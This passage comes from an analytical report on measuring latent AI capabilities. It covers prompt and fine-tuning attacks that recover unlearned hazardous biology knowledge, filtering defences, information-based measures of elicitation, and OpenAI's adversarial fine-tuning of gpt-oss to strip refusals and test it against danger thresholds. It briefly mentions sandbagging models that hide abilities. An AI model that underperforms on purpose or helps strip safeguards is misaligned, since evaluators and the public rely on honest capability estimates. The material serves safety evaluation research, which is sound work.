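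This evidence is useful, but weaker than results from 65 independent models would be, because most of the 65 are successive versions of eight models, all built from the same original. In that original model, the best prompt attack reached 0.75 and the best tampering attack reached 0.71. Fine-tuning therefore seems to give a cautious estimate when something has suppressed the knowledge, but perhaps not when the model already shows it. The estimate can also be far too cautious. For representation rerouting it is 0.66, although no prompt attack exceeded 0.28.

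An upper estimate need not predict which models are most vulnerable to prompts, and the evidence for prediction is weaker. The attacks whose results correlated best with those of prompt attacks were changing activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on biology papers, which provides the upper estimate, behaved differently from all the others. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict a model's worst result under prompting, including tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83, which increased the variance explained from about 59% to 69%.

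The correlations were weaker for the Institute's private attack. They were weaker still when the researchers switched to a different biology test, also from the Institute, and corrected for each model's ordinary WMDP score. A tampered WMDP score may therefore help predict how a model will respond to other attacks on the same questions, but it is a poor predictor of performance on other dangerous tasks.

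*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for doubt. It uses one model to write prompts for an unlearned model, keep those that bring it closest to the right answer, and rewrite them, with up to 4,220 attempts per question. Rybak and colleagues tested this on 100 WMDP biology questions and six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Prompts alone raised the score from 32% to 93% for one unlearning method and from 26% to 85% for another, but the scores for two others reached only 31% and 33%.

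Models unlearned with two of the methods, NPO and SimNPO, had relearned in much the same way under fine-tuning, but prompts reached 60% on one and 33% on the other. The order was reversed on a separate test about fictitious people. Rybak and colleagues conclude that relearning does not reliably show which models are vulnerable to prompts. This undermines the use of relearning to rank models. Che and colleagues' upper estimate could still hold, because it only requires fine-tuning to recover at least as much as prompts do.

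The 93% is also hard to accept as recovered knowledge. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70% in Che and colleagues' tests, so unless the 100 questions were unusually easy, the unlearned model appeared to outperform the original. The model writing the prompts had access to the correct letter, and the search rewarded any prompt that made the target more likely to choose it. Some prompts may have pushed the target toward that letter without recovering any knowledge. Running the same search with a wrong letter as the goal would show how often this happens. Prompts can probably recover some unlearned knowledge, but the REBEL scores don't show how much.

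### Did the knowledge return, or did the training supply it?

In some of these attacks, the fine-tuning could have taught the model the answers. Li and colleagues built the biology forget set from papers that were also sources for WMDP questions, so a model that does better on WMDP after training on those papers may have learned some of the answers from them. This applies to several of Che and colleagues' fine-tuning runs and to the test that Ataee and Triantafillou used.

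The gain from the single step on harmless biology texts is much harder to explain as new learning. Che and colleagues cut each of the 64 texts off at 512 tokens, so the model saw at most 32,768 tokens, or about 25,000 words, of general biology. After correction for guessing, a rise of 25 points means the model could answer an additional third or so of the questions. The texts are unlikely to contain that many answers about dangerous viruses and laboratory methods, and one weight update is unlikely to have taught them. It is much more plausible that the step disturbed whatever was blocking the knowledge.

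Training on unrelated Wikipedia text is a cleaner check because the text contains almost nothing about the subject. If the score rises, the knowledge was very probably still there. A score that doesn't rise is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because Che and colleagues also used Wikipedia text as the retain set during unlearning. The models had already been trained to keep their activations on such text unchanged, so more of it may not disturb the suppression. Rounding the weights to fewer digits is a still cleaner check because, like random noise, it adds no facts. Ataee and Triantafillou cite earlier research in which rounding was enough to restore supposedly unlearned knowledge.

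One of the ten defences that Rosati and colleagues tested was a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data, which makes it close to a control that never had the knowledge. At the one learning rate where all ten models passed 60%, the nine unlearned models took between 20 and 66 steps on average to do so, and the filtered model took 126. The unlearned models relearned faster, as one would expect if they had kept much of the knowledge.

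But the comparison is rough because the filtered model had a different design and much less training, and it started at 41%, well above chance. Rosati and colleagues also ran the attack on an ordinary Llama model that had not undergone unlearning, and its score rose from 48% to 61% in ten steps. Some of the gain in every model may therefore come from learning the subject or the format of the test.

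Relearning speed can also mislead in the other direction, because a defence can make a model harder to train without removing any knowledge. Rosati and colleagues' defence, SpecDef, rescales some weights so that the model's outputs stay essentially the same but ordinary fine-tuning breaks it. The researchers also proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo this kind of defence by enlarging the model. In one small model, this took roughly four to ten times as many weights.

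*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports a similar result for filtering. A simple rescaling left an unfiltered model's outputs unchanged but made it relearn more slowly than a filtered one under a limited form of fine-tuning. If someone has designed a model to resist training, slow relearning is not evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

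For the unlearning methods in Che and colleagues' experiment, there is still strong evidence that models retain the knowledge. Recovery from fine-tuning on harmless texts and from a single training step supports this more than the highest recovered scores do. If an unlearned model is still fluent, an evaluator should treat its WMDP score as a measure of what it shows under prompting, and assume that anyone who can fine-tune it can recover most of the original ability.

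### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Developers can instead remove hazardous documents before training starts, as OpenAI did with some material for its open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology vocabulary, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A gentler version ran some of the flagged documents through a classifier and kept those it classified as harmless.

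The filtered models did poorly on hazardous biology and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of related text over 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. Rosati and colleagues later used a fairly high learning rate to raise the most strictly filtered model's score above 60% in 126 steps. At a third of that rate, the score was still 48% after 510 steps. The 10,000-step result therefore applies only to the particular attacks tested, and a developer who relies on filtering needs to test several.

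Direct comparisons still favour filtering over unlearning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared RMU with several kinds of filter in models of up to 1.8 billion weights, counting the fine-tuning tokens each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At the largest size, a model trained with whole documents filtered out needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, and one trained with individual words or word fragments filtered out needed 13 times as many. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size. The RMU model also improved sharply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually. One would expect this pattern if fine-tuning removed a block in the RMU model but taught the filtered models something new.

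The latest work, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), combines filtering with active suppression, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data. Then, once every 50 training steps, they added a step that made the model worse at predicting a selection of the discarded documents. In a model with about one billion weights, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to reach the unfiltered model's level, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Adding RMU to filtering raised the requirement only to 0.15 million. The advantage over filtering alone was threefold in their smallest model and twentyfold in their largest. The method did little damage to general ability, although performance in biology fell somewhat.

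Twenty times as much text is still only 2.09 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the about 20 billion that the largest model trained on. An attacker could easily collect that much medical text. Glarou and Jaggi also measured how well the models predicted the text of medical papers, and a model can improve at that partly by picking up the style. When the attack ended, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a model large enough to be dangerous.

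O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt, where a search tool might put it. More resistance to fine-tuning would not fix this. Adding circuit-breaking helped, but none of their defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. A developer who tests a filtered model without search tools could therefore place it below a threshold that it would cross in ordinary use.

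The kind of safeguard also affects what a developer should conclude when fine-tuning raises a score. An attacker fine-tuning an unlearned model may need only a little harmless text, because the knowledge is still in the model. If the model's training data was well filtered, the attacker has to supply most of the knowledge, and must find it, recognise what is accurate and pay for the training. An attacker who can do all that gains less from the model, so the filtered model's marginal risk (the risk it adds beyond what people could do with other tools) is smaller, even if both models end up with the same score.

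## Capabilities nobody hid, and how small a change brings them out

Password locks, sandbagging prompts and unlearning all suppress an ability the model already had. Most models that developers assess have no such history, so if fine-tuning raises a low score, the developer has to judge from the size of the change to the model whether the ability was already there. Several research groups have tried to measure how small a change can bring out an ability.

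### Small blue circles

Image models provide the clearest demonstration that an ability can exist before ordinary prompts reach it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on 32-by-32-pixel pictures of single circles. The training set had 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. The prompt was a short list of numbers giving the colour and size. To draw a small blue circle, a model had to combine a size and a colour it had only seen separately. A classifier checked whether it had succeeded.

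Park and colleagues saved each model at many points during training and tried to get it to produce a small blue circle in three ways: with an ordinary prompt, with an exaggerated prompt that specified a stronger blue than usual, and by editing the model's internal representation to add or subtract the component for a concept such as blue. With the ordinary prompt, some of the five training runs reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and the others never did. The exaggerated prompt and the edit both worked in every run from about 6,000 steps.

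Neither method worked before that point, so the edit alone could not make an untrained model draw the circle. The researchers also took a finished model's component for translating prompts into internal representations and put it into versions from earlier in training. With this component, the model began to respond correctly to ordinary prompts at about the same stage of training. Later training therefore seems to have taught the model mainly to connect the prompt with an ability it already had.

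This connection may never form. In a test with photographs of celebrities, the training images included no women with hats. Internal edits began to produce women with hats after about 500,000 training steps, but an ordinary prompt for one still produced mostly women without hats after two million.

This is good evidence that latent capabilities can arise without anyone hiding them. But an exaggerated prompt was enough to produce the small blue circles, so an evaluator who tried unusual prompts would have found them without changing the model's internals. Drawing a familiar shape in a familiar colour is also very different from planning a laboratory procedure, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from artificial data.

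They suggest that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities "suddenly and consistently". Later work on small language models supports "suddenly" better than "consistently". *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined models with 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs per size that differed only in their random starting point. Some abilities appeared abruptly, when a model learned particular patterns for moving information between tokens, but the timing was random. The paper cites earlier research which found that, on many tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail completely depending on the starting point. A developer therefore can't assume that two models trained the same way have the same latent abilities.

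### From thousands of parameters to thirteen

Training that changes only a few of a language model's parameters (the adjustable numbers, such as its weights) has little room to store a new skill. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Donoway, Joren and colleagues, uses this idea to measure elicitation. The researchers trained a few randomly chosen parameters and measured how much this closed the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap. Closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions. The pattern held across model families and sizes, including reasoning models, and across several subjects and task formats.

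At 16 bits per parameter, ten parameters can hold 20 bytes, about three or four words of text, which is too little for a course in arithmetic. Ten thousand could hold 20,000 bytes, or roughly 3,000 words, which is enough for some content, although training rarely uses that space fully. So the argument that the model must already have had the skill is strongest for the first half of the gap.

Gains in the first half of the gap are also the most likely to be superficial. A pretrained model may be able to answer correctly but instead continue the text with another question, or answer in a form the grader rejects. Fine-tuning can correct that quickly. Recovering half the gap with a few parameters shows that the model had little to learn to score better, but some of what it learned may only have been how to answer.

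Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with a method called TinyLoRA. They kept the original weights fixed and added an adjustment controlled by a few trainable numbers:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

Here W is one of the model's weight matrices, and U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W. The matrices P are random and stay fixed, so training changes only the numbers v. Many layers can share the same v. Changing one of these numbers shifts a very large set of weights together, in a pattern fixed before training.

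With 13 such numbers, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 76% to 91%. With 120, the score reached 95%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, so training could add at most 208 bits of information to the model. The model must therefore already have had nearly all of the mathematics.

The rise on GSM8K probably overstates how much the reasoning improved. Morris and colleagues also quote an earlier study's score of 88% for the same model without the extra training, so much of the 15-point gain might come from how they prompted and graded it. Their results on harder mathematics are more persuasive. Another run that trained only 13 parameters raised the average across six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion. The researchers mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during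 pretraining, which would help explain why it needed fewer trained parameters than Llama. That would make the scores a less reliable measure of reasoning, but it wouldn't weaken the case that the ability was already in the model.

How many parameters are needed depends heavily on the training method. When Morris and colleagues trained the same model to imitate written solutions, it reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. They estimate that imitation needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Their explanation is that a written solution contains many incidental choices of wording, and a model learning to imitate it uses capacity on those as well as on the mathematics. A reward carries less information, but all of it concerns whether the answer was right.

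A developer who had tried only imitation might have concluded that the model needed to learn a lot of new mathematics. The minimum number of parameters is therefore hard to establish, and the 2025 paper describes its figures as upper bounds.

### Counting the bits

Parameters are a crude unit because one parameter may store a lot of information and another almost none. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose counting the useful information a model absorbs from its training examples, which they call excess description length (EDL).

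It rests on a link between prediction and compression. If a model assigns the correct answer probability p, someone using the model's predictions as a code needs −log₂ p bits to transmit that answer. An answer with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/4 takes two, and one with probability near 1 takes almost none.

Suppose two people have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only one has the answers, which Donoway and colleagues call labels. That person encodes the first label using the model's predictions and sends it. Both then train their copies on it in the same way. The second label may now take fewer bits to send, because the model has learned something from the first. Once all n labels have been sent, both people have the same trained model, and the total number of bits is how many it took to send the labels while the model was learning them.

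Some of that cost would remain however well the model had learned, because even the final model is unsure of some answers. Donoway and colleagues subtract it:

EDL = Σ −log₂ pᵢ − n × L.

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to label i just before training on it, and the sum runs over all n training examples. L is the average number of bits the final model needs to encode the label of a new question. The final model may have trained for several more passes through the same examples.

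L uses new questions, so memorisation doesn't count. If the training labels are random, the model may memorise them all, but it does no better on new questions and the EDL is close to zero.

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the calculation. Two models take a four-option test, and both start by guessing, so encoding the first label takes 2 bits for each model. Model A has the relevant knowledge but needs one example to identify what kind of answer to give. After that, each label takes 0.2 bits. Model B lacks the knowledge, and the bits it needs per label fall steadily from 2 to 0.2 over 800 examples, averaging 1.1.

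| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 8 | 800 |
| Bits for the labels during learning | 2 + 7 × 0.2 = 3.4 | 800 × 1.1 = 880 |
| Bits for as many new labels after training | 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 | 800 × 0.2 = 160 |
| EDL | 1.8 | 720 |

After training, both models give the right answer to a typical new question a probability of about 87%. B absorbed 400 times as much information as A to reach that level, but an evaluator who looked only at scores before and after training could not tell them apart.

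EDL also changes differently for A and B as the amount of training data grows. A absorbs 1.8 bits in total whether it trains on one example, eight or 800, so the figure per example falls from 1.8 to about 0.2 and then to about 0.002. B absorbs almost nothing from the first few examples, because they contain little information about the rest of the subject. If training stops after 400 examples, B has absorbed 0.45 bits per example, and after 800 it has absorbed 0.9. The figure starts to fall only once B has learned the subject, and with 8,000 examples it is 0.09.

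Donoway and colleagues reach the same shape with a model of a task that consists of K separate facts, each of which the learner has to meet at least once. If learning a fact saves Δ bits whenever it comes up, the expected EDL per example is

(KΔ/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)].

This rises while the learner is still encountering new facts, peaks when n is about 1.79K, and then falls. For a subject with 100 such facts, the peak would be at about 179 examples. The researchers present this as an illustration, since real subjects do not divide into equal and independent facts, but it explains why a rise followed by a fall suggests teaching, while a fall from the start suggests the model needed only to learn what the task required.

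### Applying the measure to real models

*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper, uses EDL to distinguish elicitation from teaching in several families of language models. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its best possible score.

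Donoway and colleagues summarise the experiments that accompany their theory. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and the smaller-scale TinyStories-1B on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. EDL per token fell steadily as the training set grew if the models already had the skill, but EDL first rose if they lacked it. Randomly shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero.

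In the most informative experiment, researchers taught a model multiplication written with the usual operator, then measured how much information it needed for a related task. This training reduced that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation. This is much better evidence than a comparison between different tasks, which might differ in difficulty or format. The researchers knew the model had the underlying skill because they had taught it.

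The measure also helps explain when training a few parameters is enough. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Donoway and colleagues divided EDL by the number of parameters trained and looked for the point at which LoRA began to do worse than full fine-tuning. That point was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and 1 bit or more for teaching.

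A developer can't use these thresholds to classify a single training run. If a developer trains all of a model's 8 billion weights on a task that supplies 80,000 bits, the result is 0.00001 bits per parameter, even if the model had no prior ability at the task. To use the thresholds, the developer has to train versions with different numbers of parameters and find where performance starts to drop. Donoway and colleagues also say that the exact values are observations they have no theory to explain.

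### Where the line between eliciting and teaching falls

A usable cut-off would be an amount of information below which a developer could say that training had elicited an ability, and above which it had taught one. The studies support such a judgment at the extremes, since 26 bytes is too little to hold a chemistry course, while a change of several megabytes could hold whole books on the subject.

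The 2025 paper found that performance rises with the number of trained parameters along a smooth S-shaped curve, the logistic function. If 100 parameters closed half the gap and 10,000 closed 95%, and the curve followed the logarithm of the number, then 10 parameters would close about 19% and 1,000 about 81%. Each tenfold increase helps, and there is no particular number at which elicitation is complete.

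*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports similar results using a different measure, the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a chosen level of performance. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough to adapt pretrained models to mathematics, translation and following instructions. At intermediate stages of training, models that had only been pretrained often needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to perform strongly, but after post-training (the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant) less than a kilobyte was enough.

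An ability can therefore become easier to reach by a factor of a thousand or more as training proceeds. If a program under a kilobyte is enough to bring the ability out, it is hard to deny that it was already in the model. It makes little sense to say this when the program is a gigabyte, because the program could contain most of what the task requires. A developer could set a threshold between these sizes, but it would be a convention.

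Real subjects also mix elicitation and teaching. A model may know most of virology but lack a few steps of one procedure, so the same fine-tuning run elicits what it knows and teaches the missing steps. *Bits That Count* therefore describes EDL as identifying the predominant kind of learning. Donoway and colleagues show why an average can hide an important exception. If a rule saves Δ bits on a fraction π of questions, learning it improves the average by only πΔ. If a missing laboratory step matters for one question in a hundred and learning it saves 2 bits each time, the average improves by only 0.02 bits per question. The overall result could look like elicitation even though the training taught the one step an attacker needed.

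EDL also depends on the training procedure. In the invented example, suppose that with a lower learning rate, model A's eight labels take 2, 1.8, 1.6 and so on down to 0.6 bits to encode, and that further passes through the same examples bring it to the same final performance. The labels then take 10.4 bits in total during learning, and the EDL is 8.8 instead of 1.8, although model A's prior knowledge is the same in both cases. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as a real property of learning, since some procedures extract information more efficiently than others, and they advise keeping the procedure fixed when comparing models. That is reasonable for research, but a limit of, say, five bits would give different verdicts in different laboratories.

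The model's starting point can also distort the result. If a model favours wrong answers so strongly that it gives the first correct label a probability of only 1/64, that label takes 6 bits to encode. A sandbagging model might therefore have a higher EDL than an honest one with the same knowledge, because EDL doesn't separate the information needed to overcome the habit of answering wrongly from the information needed to indicate the task.

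Learning an answer format creates a similar problem. It takes few bits, but the quick early improvement it produces can look like eliciting a skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format first. This is easy when the answer is a multiple-choice letter, but harder with a written laboratory protocol, where the same sentences contain the layout, the wording and the knowledge.

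Training a small part of a model can fail to bring out something the model can already do. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B to answer English questions in Greek, which it can already do if a user asks. They had to update at least 25% of the trainable parameters to get about the same result as updating all of them, compared with 5% when they trained it to express distress, which it already tends to do in long conversations. A small update may therefore fail because the model has a strong habit of doing something else, not because it lacks the ability.

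Comparing the tested model with a control model that lacks knowledge of the subject avoids some of these problems. If the tested model reaches the same score on new questions with a hundredth of the information the control needs, it very probably had most of the ability already. The multiplication experiment is a small version of this design. But for a leading model, a fair control would need similar general ability, and training it would cost far more than the fine-tuning.

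There is also no tested value to adopt for danger thresholds. The tasks in *Bits That Count* include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, and the thirteen-parameter experiments used mathematics. None of these is dangerous. A developer could calculate EDL on WMDP, where encoding a label takes 2 bits if the model is guessing, but that would only show how the model acquired the ability to answer questions. To learn whether fine-tuning had elicited the ability to guide someone through a dangerous procedure, the developer would need expert-written examples of that guidance, with more held back for testing. The estimate of EDL is also noisiest when there are only a few examples.

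### Few bits, scarce data

Even a reliable measure of bits would not show how easily an attacker could obtain them. A six-digit code that opens a safe contains about 20 bits of information, but an attacker may have no way of finding it. The information needed for fine-tuning can also be hard to get. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight versions of a procedure, and only one works. Specifying the working version takes 3 bits, since log₂ 8 = 3, but somebody may have spent a year in a laboratory finding out which one it was.

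EDL leaves out part of this effort by design. It is defined by an exchange in which both people already have the questions, so it counts only the labels. Anyone can write more questions for a school test, but for a dangerous procedure, knowing which questions to ask and what details to include may take as much expertise as answering them. Even the labels can be hard to get, since 50 yes-or-no answers can carry very few bits and still depend on experiments that only a handful of specialists have done.

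The thirteen-parameter result shows that a change can take little space to store but much more work to find. The finished adjustment is 208 bits long. To find it, Morris and colleagues had the model attempt 7,500 problems four times in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 answers to grade. If each grade is either right or wrong, the grades supplied at most 90,000 bits, and much less if most were predictable. EDL doesn't yet determine which figure to use, because Donoway and colleagues developed it for training on written answers and leave reinforcement learning to later work.

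A program can do this grading for mathematics, but an attacker with no reliable way to grade laboratory protocols could not repeat the search, however short the final adjustment. If someone who could grade them published the adjustment, though, everyone with the same open-weight model could apply it with almost no effort, and an adjustment of thirteen numbers would fit in a text message.

Conversely, the roughly two million tokens of medical text that restored filtered knowledge in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model hold far more than a few bits, yet they are easy to collect. An ability that an attacker must teach can therefore be easier to obtain than one the attacker only has to elicit. A developer that counted abilities toward a threshold by bits alone would rank these two cases in the wrong order. The developer also needs to know who could write, collect or grade the examples, and whether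 someone has already published the result.

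## OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as OpenAI could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and judged the result against the High level of its Preparedness Framework. This is the clearest public case of a developer comparing perturbed capability with a danger threshold. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the experiments and call the method malicious fine-tuning.

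Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that these figures describe only the released version, which attackers can change. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI therefore asked whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b until it reached High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement, the third category in its framework, because the model was far from High there and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

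The first question matters more for an open-weight model than for a chat service, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards that OpenAI requires for a High model.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and can collect specialist data. This attacker can train an existing model much further but can't build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI simulated the attacker using its own best reinforcement learning methods, which few outsiders could match at the time.

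The last assumption depends more on expertise than on money. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. An attacker with that budget could perhaps pay for the final training run, but not for the data, research and failed attempts that come before it.

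The attacker is also much more capable than the novices OpenAI's High threshold in biology is concerned with. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of their training data, and they treat the result as an upper bound on what a novice could get from the model. This is reasonable because the novice doesn't have to do the training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once somebody has made a malicious version of a model, it can spread to many users.

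Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that before testing, developers describe the attackers they have in mind by six attributes: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's description covers skill, infrastructure and money in some detail but sets no time limit, which is a significant gap because nobody can recall the model once it is released.

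### Removing refusals and adding skill

The training had two parts. In the first, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which is the usual way to make a helpful-only model. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and scores on tests such as GPQA, a graduate-level science test, stayed about the same.

The second part was meant to raise the model's skill. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on a mixture of public and internal questions, which it could search the web to answer as it reasoned. OpenAI added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because in early experiments the model was furthest from experts on that task. The mixture included the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, so a WMDP score would not have been a fair test of the finished model. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 hacking exercises with a terminal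 and a web browser.

OpenAI counted any ability the assumed attacker could elicit from the model or teach it, and did not try to separate the two. In the earlier notation, E contained whatever that attacker could plausibly do.

### Biology: close to experts on paper, weaker at debugging

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with human experts and with o3, a closed model that it had already judged below High. For biology, it used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what someone could get by evading o3's safeguards.

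| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (most common expert answer) | Between the two | About equal |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above | Below |
| Debugging published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median); 54% (consensus) | Below both | Below |
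| Debugging unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below |

The tacit knowledge test covers things that people usually learn only by working in a field. Wallace and colleagues, who tested a near-final version, scored the fine-tuned model one point above o3. In OpenAI's model card, which covers the release version, o3 is ahead. Zhang reports gpt-oss as 1.2 points behind o3. A gap this small matters little in practice, whichever model is ahead.

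The clear shortfall was in debugging, where the fine-tuned model stayed below the median expert even with extra training on this kind of problem. The test, ProtocolQA, has 108 questions. Each describes a published laboratory procedure with a serious mistake in it and the failed result, and asks how to fix it. OpenAI had changed the questions from multiple choice to short answers, which makes guessing much harder, and 19 scientists with doctorates supplied the baselines.

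TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses procedures that experts had carried out themselves and that aren't available online. It has 52 questions, one for each protocol, and twelve scientists supplied the baseline. With so few questions, a score just below the 36.4% mark is hard to interpret. A model that gets 30% of such questions right in the long run would have about a one in five chance of reaching that mark if it answered each question once.

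OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in biology. The model card cites the model's weakness at debugging and adds that a text-only model is less useful in a laboratory, where people often need help with what they see.

OpenAI also tried majority voting, an easy way to get more out of the model, but it did not improve the score on the tacit knowledge test. This suggests that the model's mistakes there were systematic rather than occasional slips. The result covers only multiple-choice questions.

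For the second question, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned model was generally the best of the four, but its lead was often small. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, did slightly better than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and was within the margin of error of all three on the long-form questions. Both the fine-tuned model and the original gpt-oss had a statistically clear lead on TroubleshootingBench. In four other tests run with SecureBio, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with a browser.

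Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. The abstract of a later version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* goes a little further and calls the "net new harm" from the release limited. The experiments support the first conclusion better than the second because they measured test scores rather than what anyone could do in a laboratory.

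### How much of the gain was skill?

The released model scored about 0 on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline. OpenAI found that helpful-only versions without the specialist training could also put together information on all five stages of the process the test covers. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from removing the refusals, so it is weak evidence of new ability.

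The remaining tests in the main set are mostly harmless questions about laboratory work. The released model refused few of them, so gains on those tests must have come from better use of the browser or from greater skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the total improvement in biology to the browser and the loss of refusals, and a smaller share to the specialist training. OpenAI could probably have found most of what it did with a much cheaper test, using a helpful-only model with a search tool.

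That may not hold for other models. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, so its researchers didn't expect more of it to change the model's general abilities dramatically. A model with less of this training could improve more.

OpenAI also checked whether limiting gpt-oss's training data had made it worse at biology. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data it had not halved. With refusals trained away in both, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini in biology.

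Wallace and colleagues infer that attackers may not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The inference is plausible, but it rests on one comparison. Nobody tried the training, and the researchers list restoring the filtered documents among the changes that might raise the scores. O'Brien and colleagues had found that much stricter filtering limits what a model knows. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) suggest that the results may differ because the groups filtered differently, and note that developers rarely publish enough detail to tell.

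### Cybersecurity: little to remove and little to add

The cybersecurity tests were mostly capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a program to recover hidden text. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. It trained the model on easier challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. On those, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error.

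In five harder tests, models had to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. No model completed any of them unaided. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in cybersecurity either. The margin was wider than in biology, because OpenAI considered even o3 well below High.

Removing refusals and browsing the web had helped most in biology, but neither helped with the cybersecurity tasks. The original model never refused these tasks. The model didn't try to search 74% of the time, and searching turned up something helpful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking.

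OpenAI also trained the model to imitate successful solutions from a stronger model, had it propose several next steps and choose the best, and let it make more attempts at each challenge. Wallace and colleagues report that none of these three methods improved the score by more than four points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

More attempts would eventually help, and the researchers estimated how many an attacker would need. They adjusted the usual formula for repeated attempts, because a model that fails once often fails again for the same reason:

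pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α measures how independent they are. If α is 1, this is the ordinary formula. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be equivalent to 10 independent ones, and with p = 0.02 the chance of at least one success would fall from 87% to 18%.

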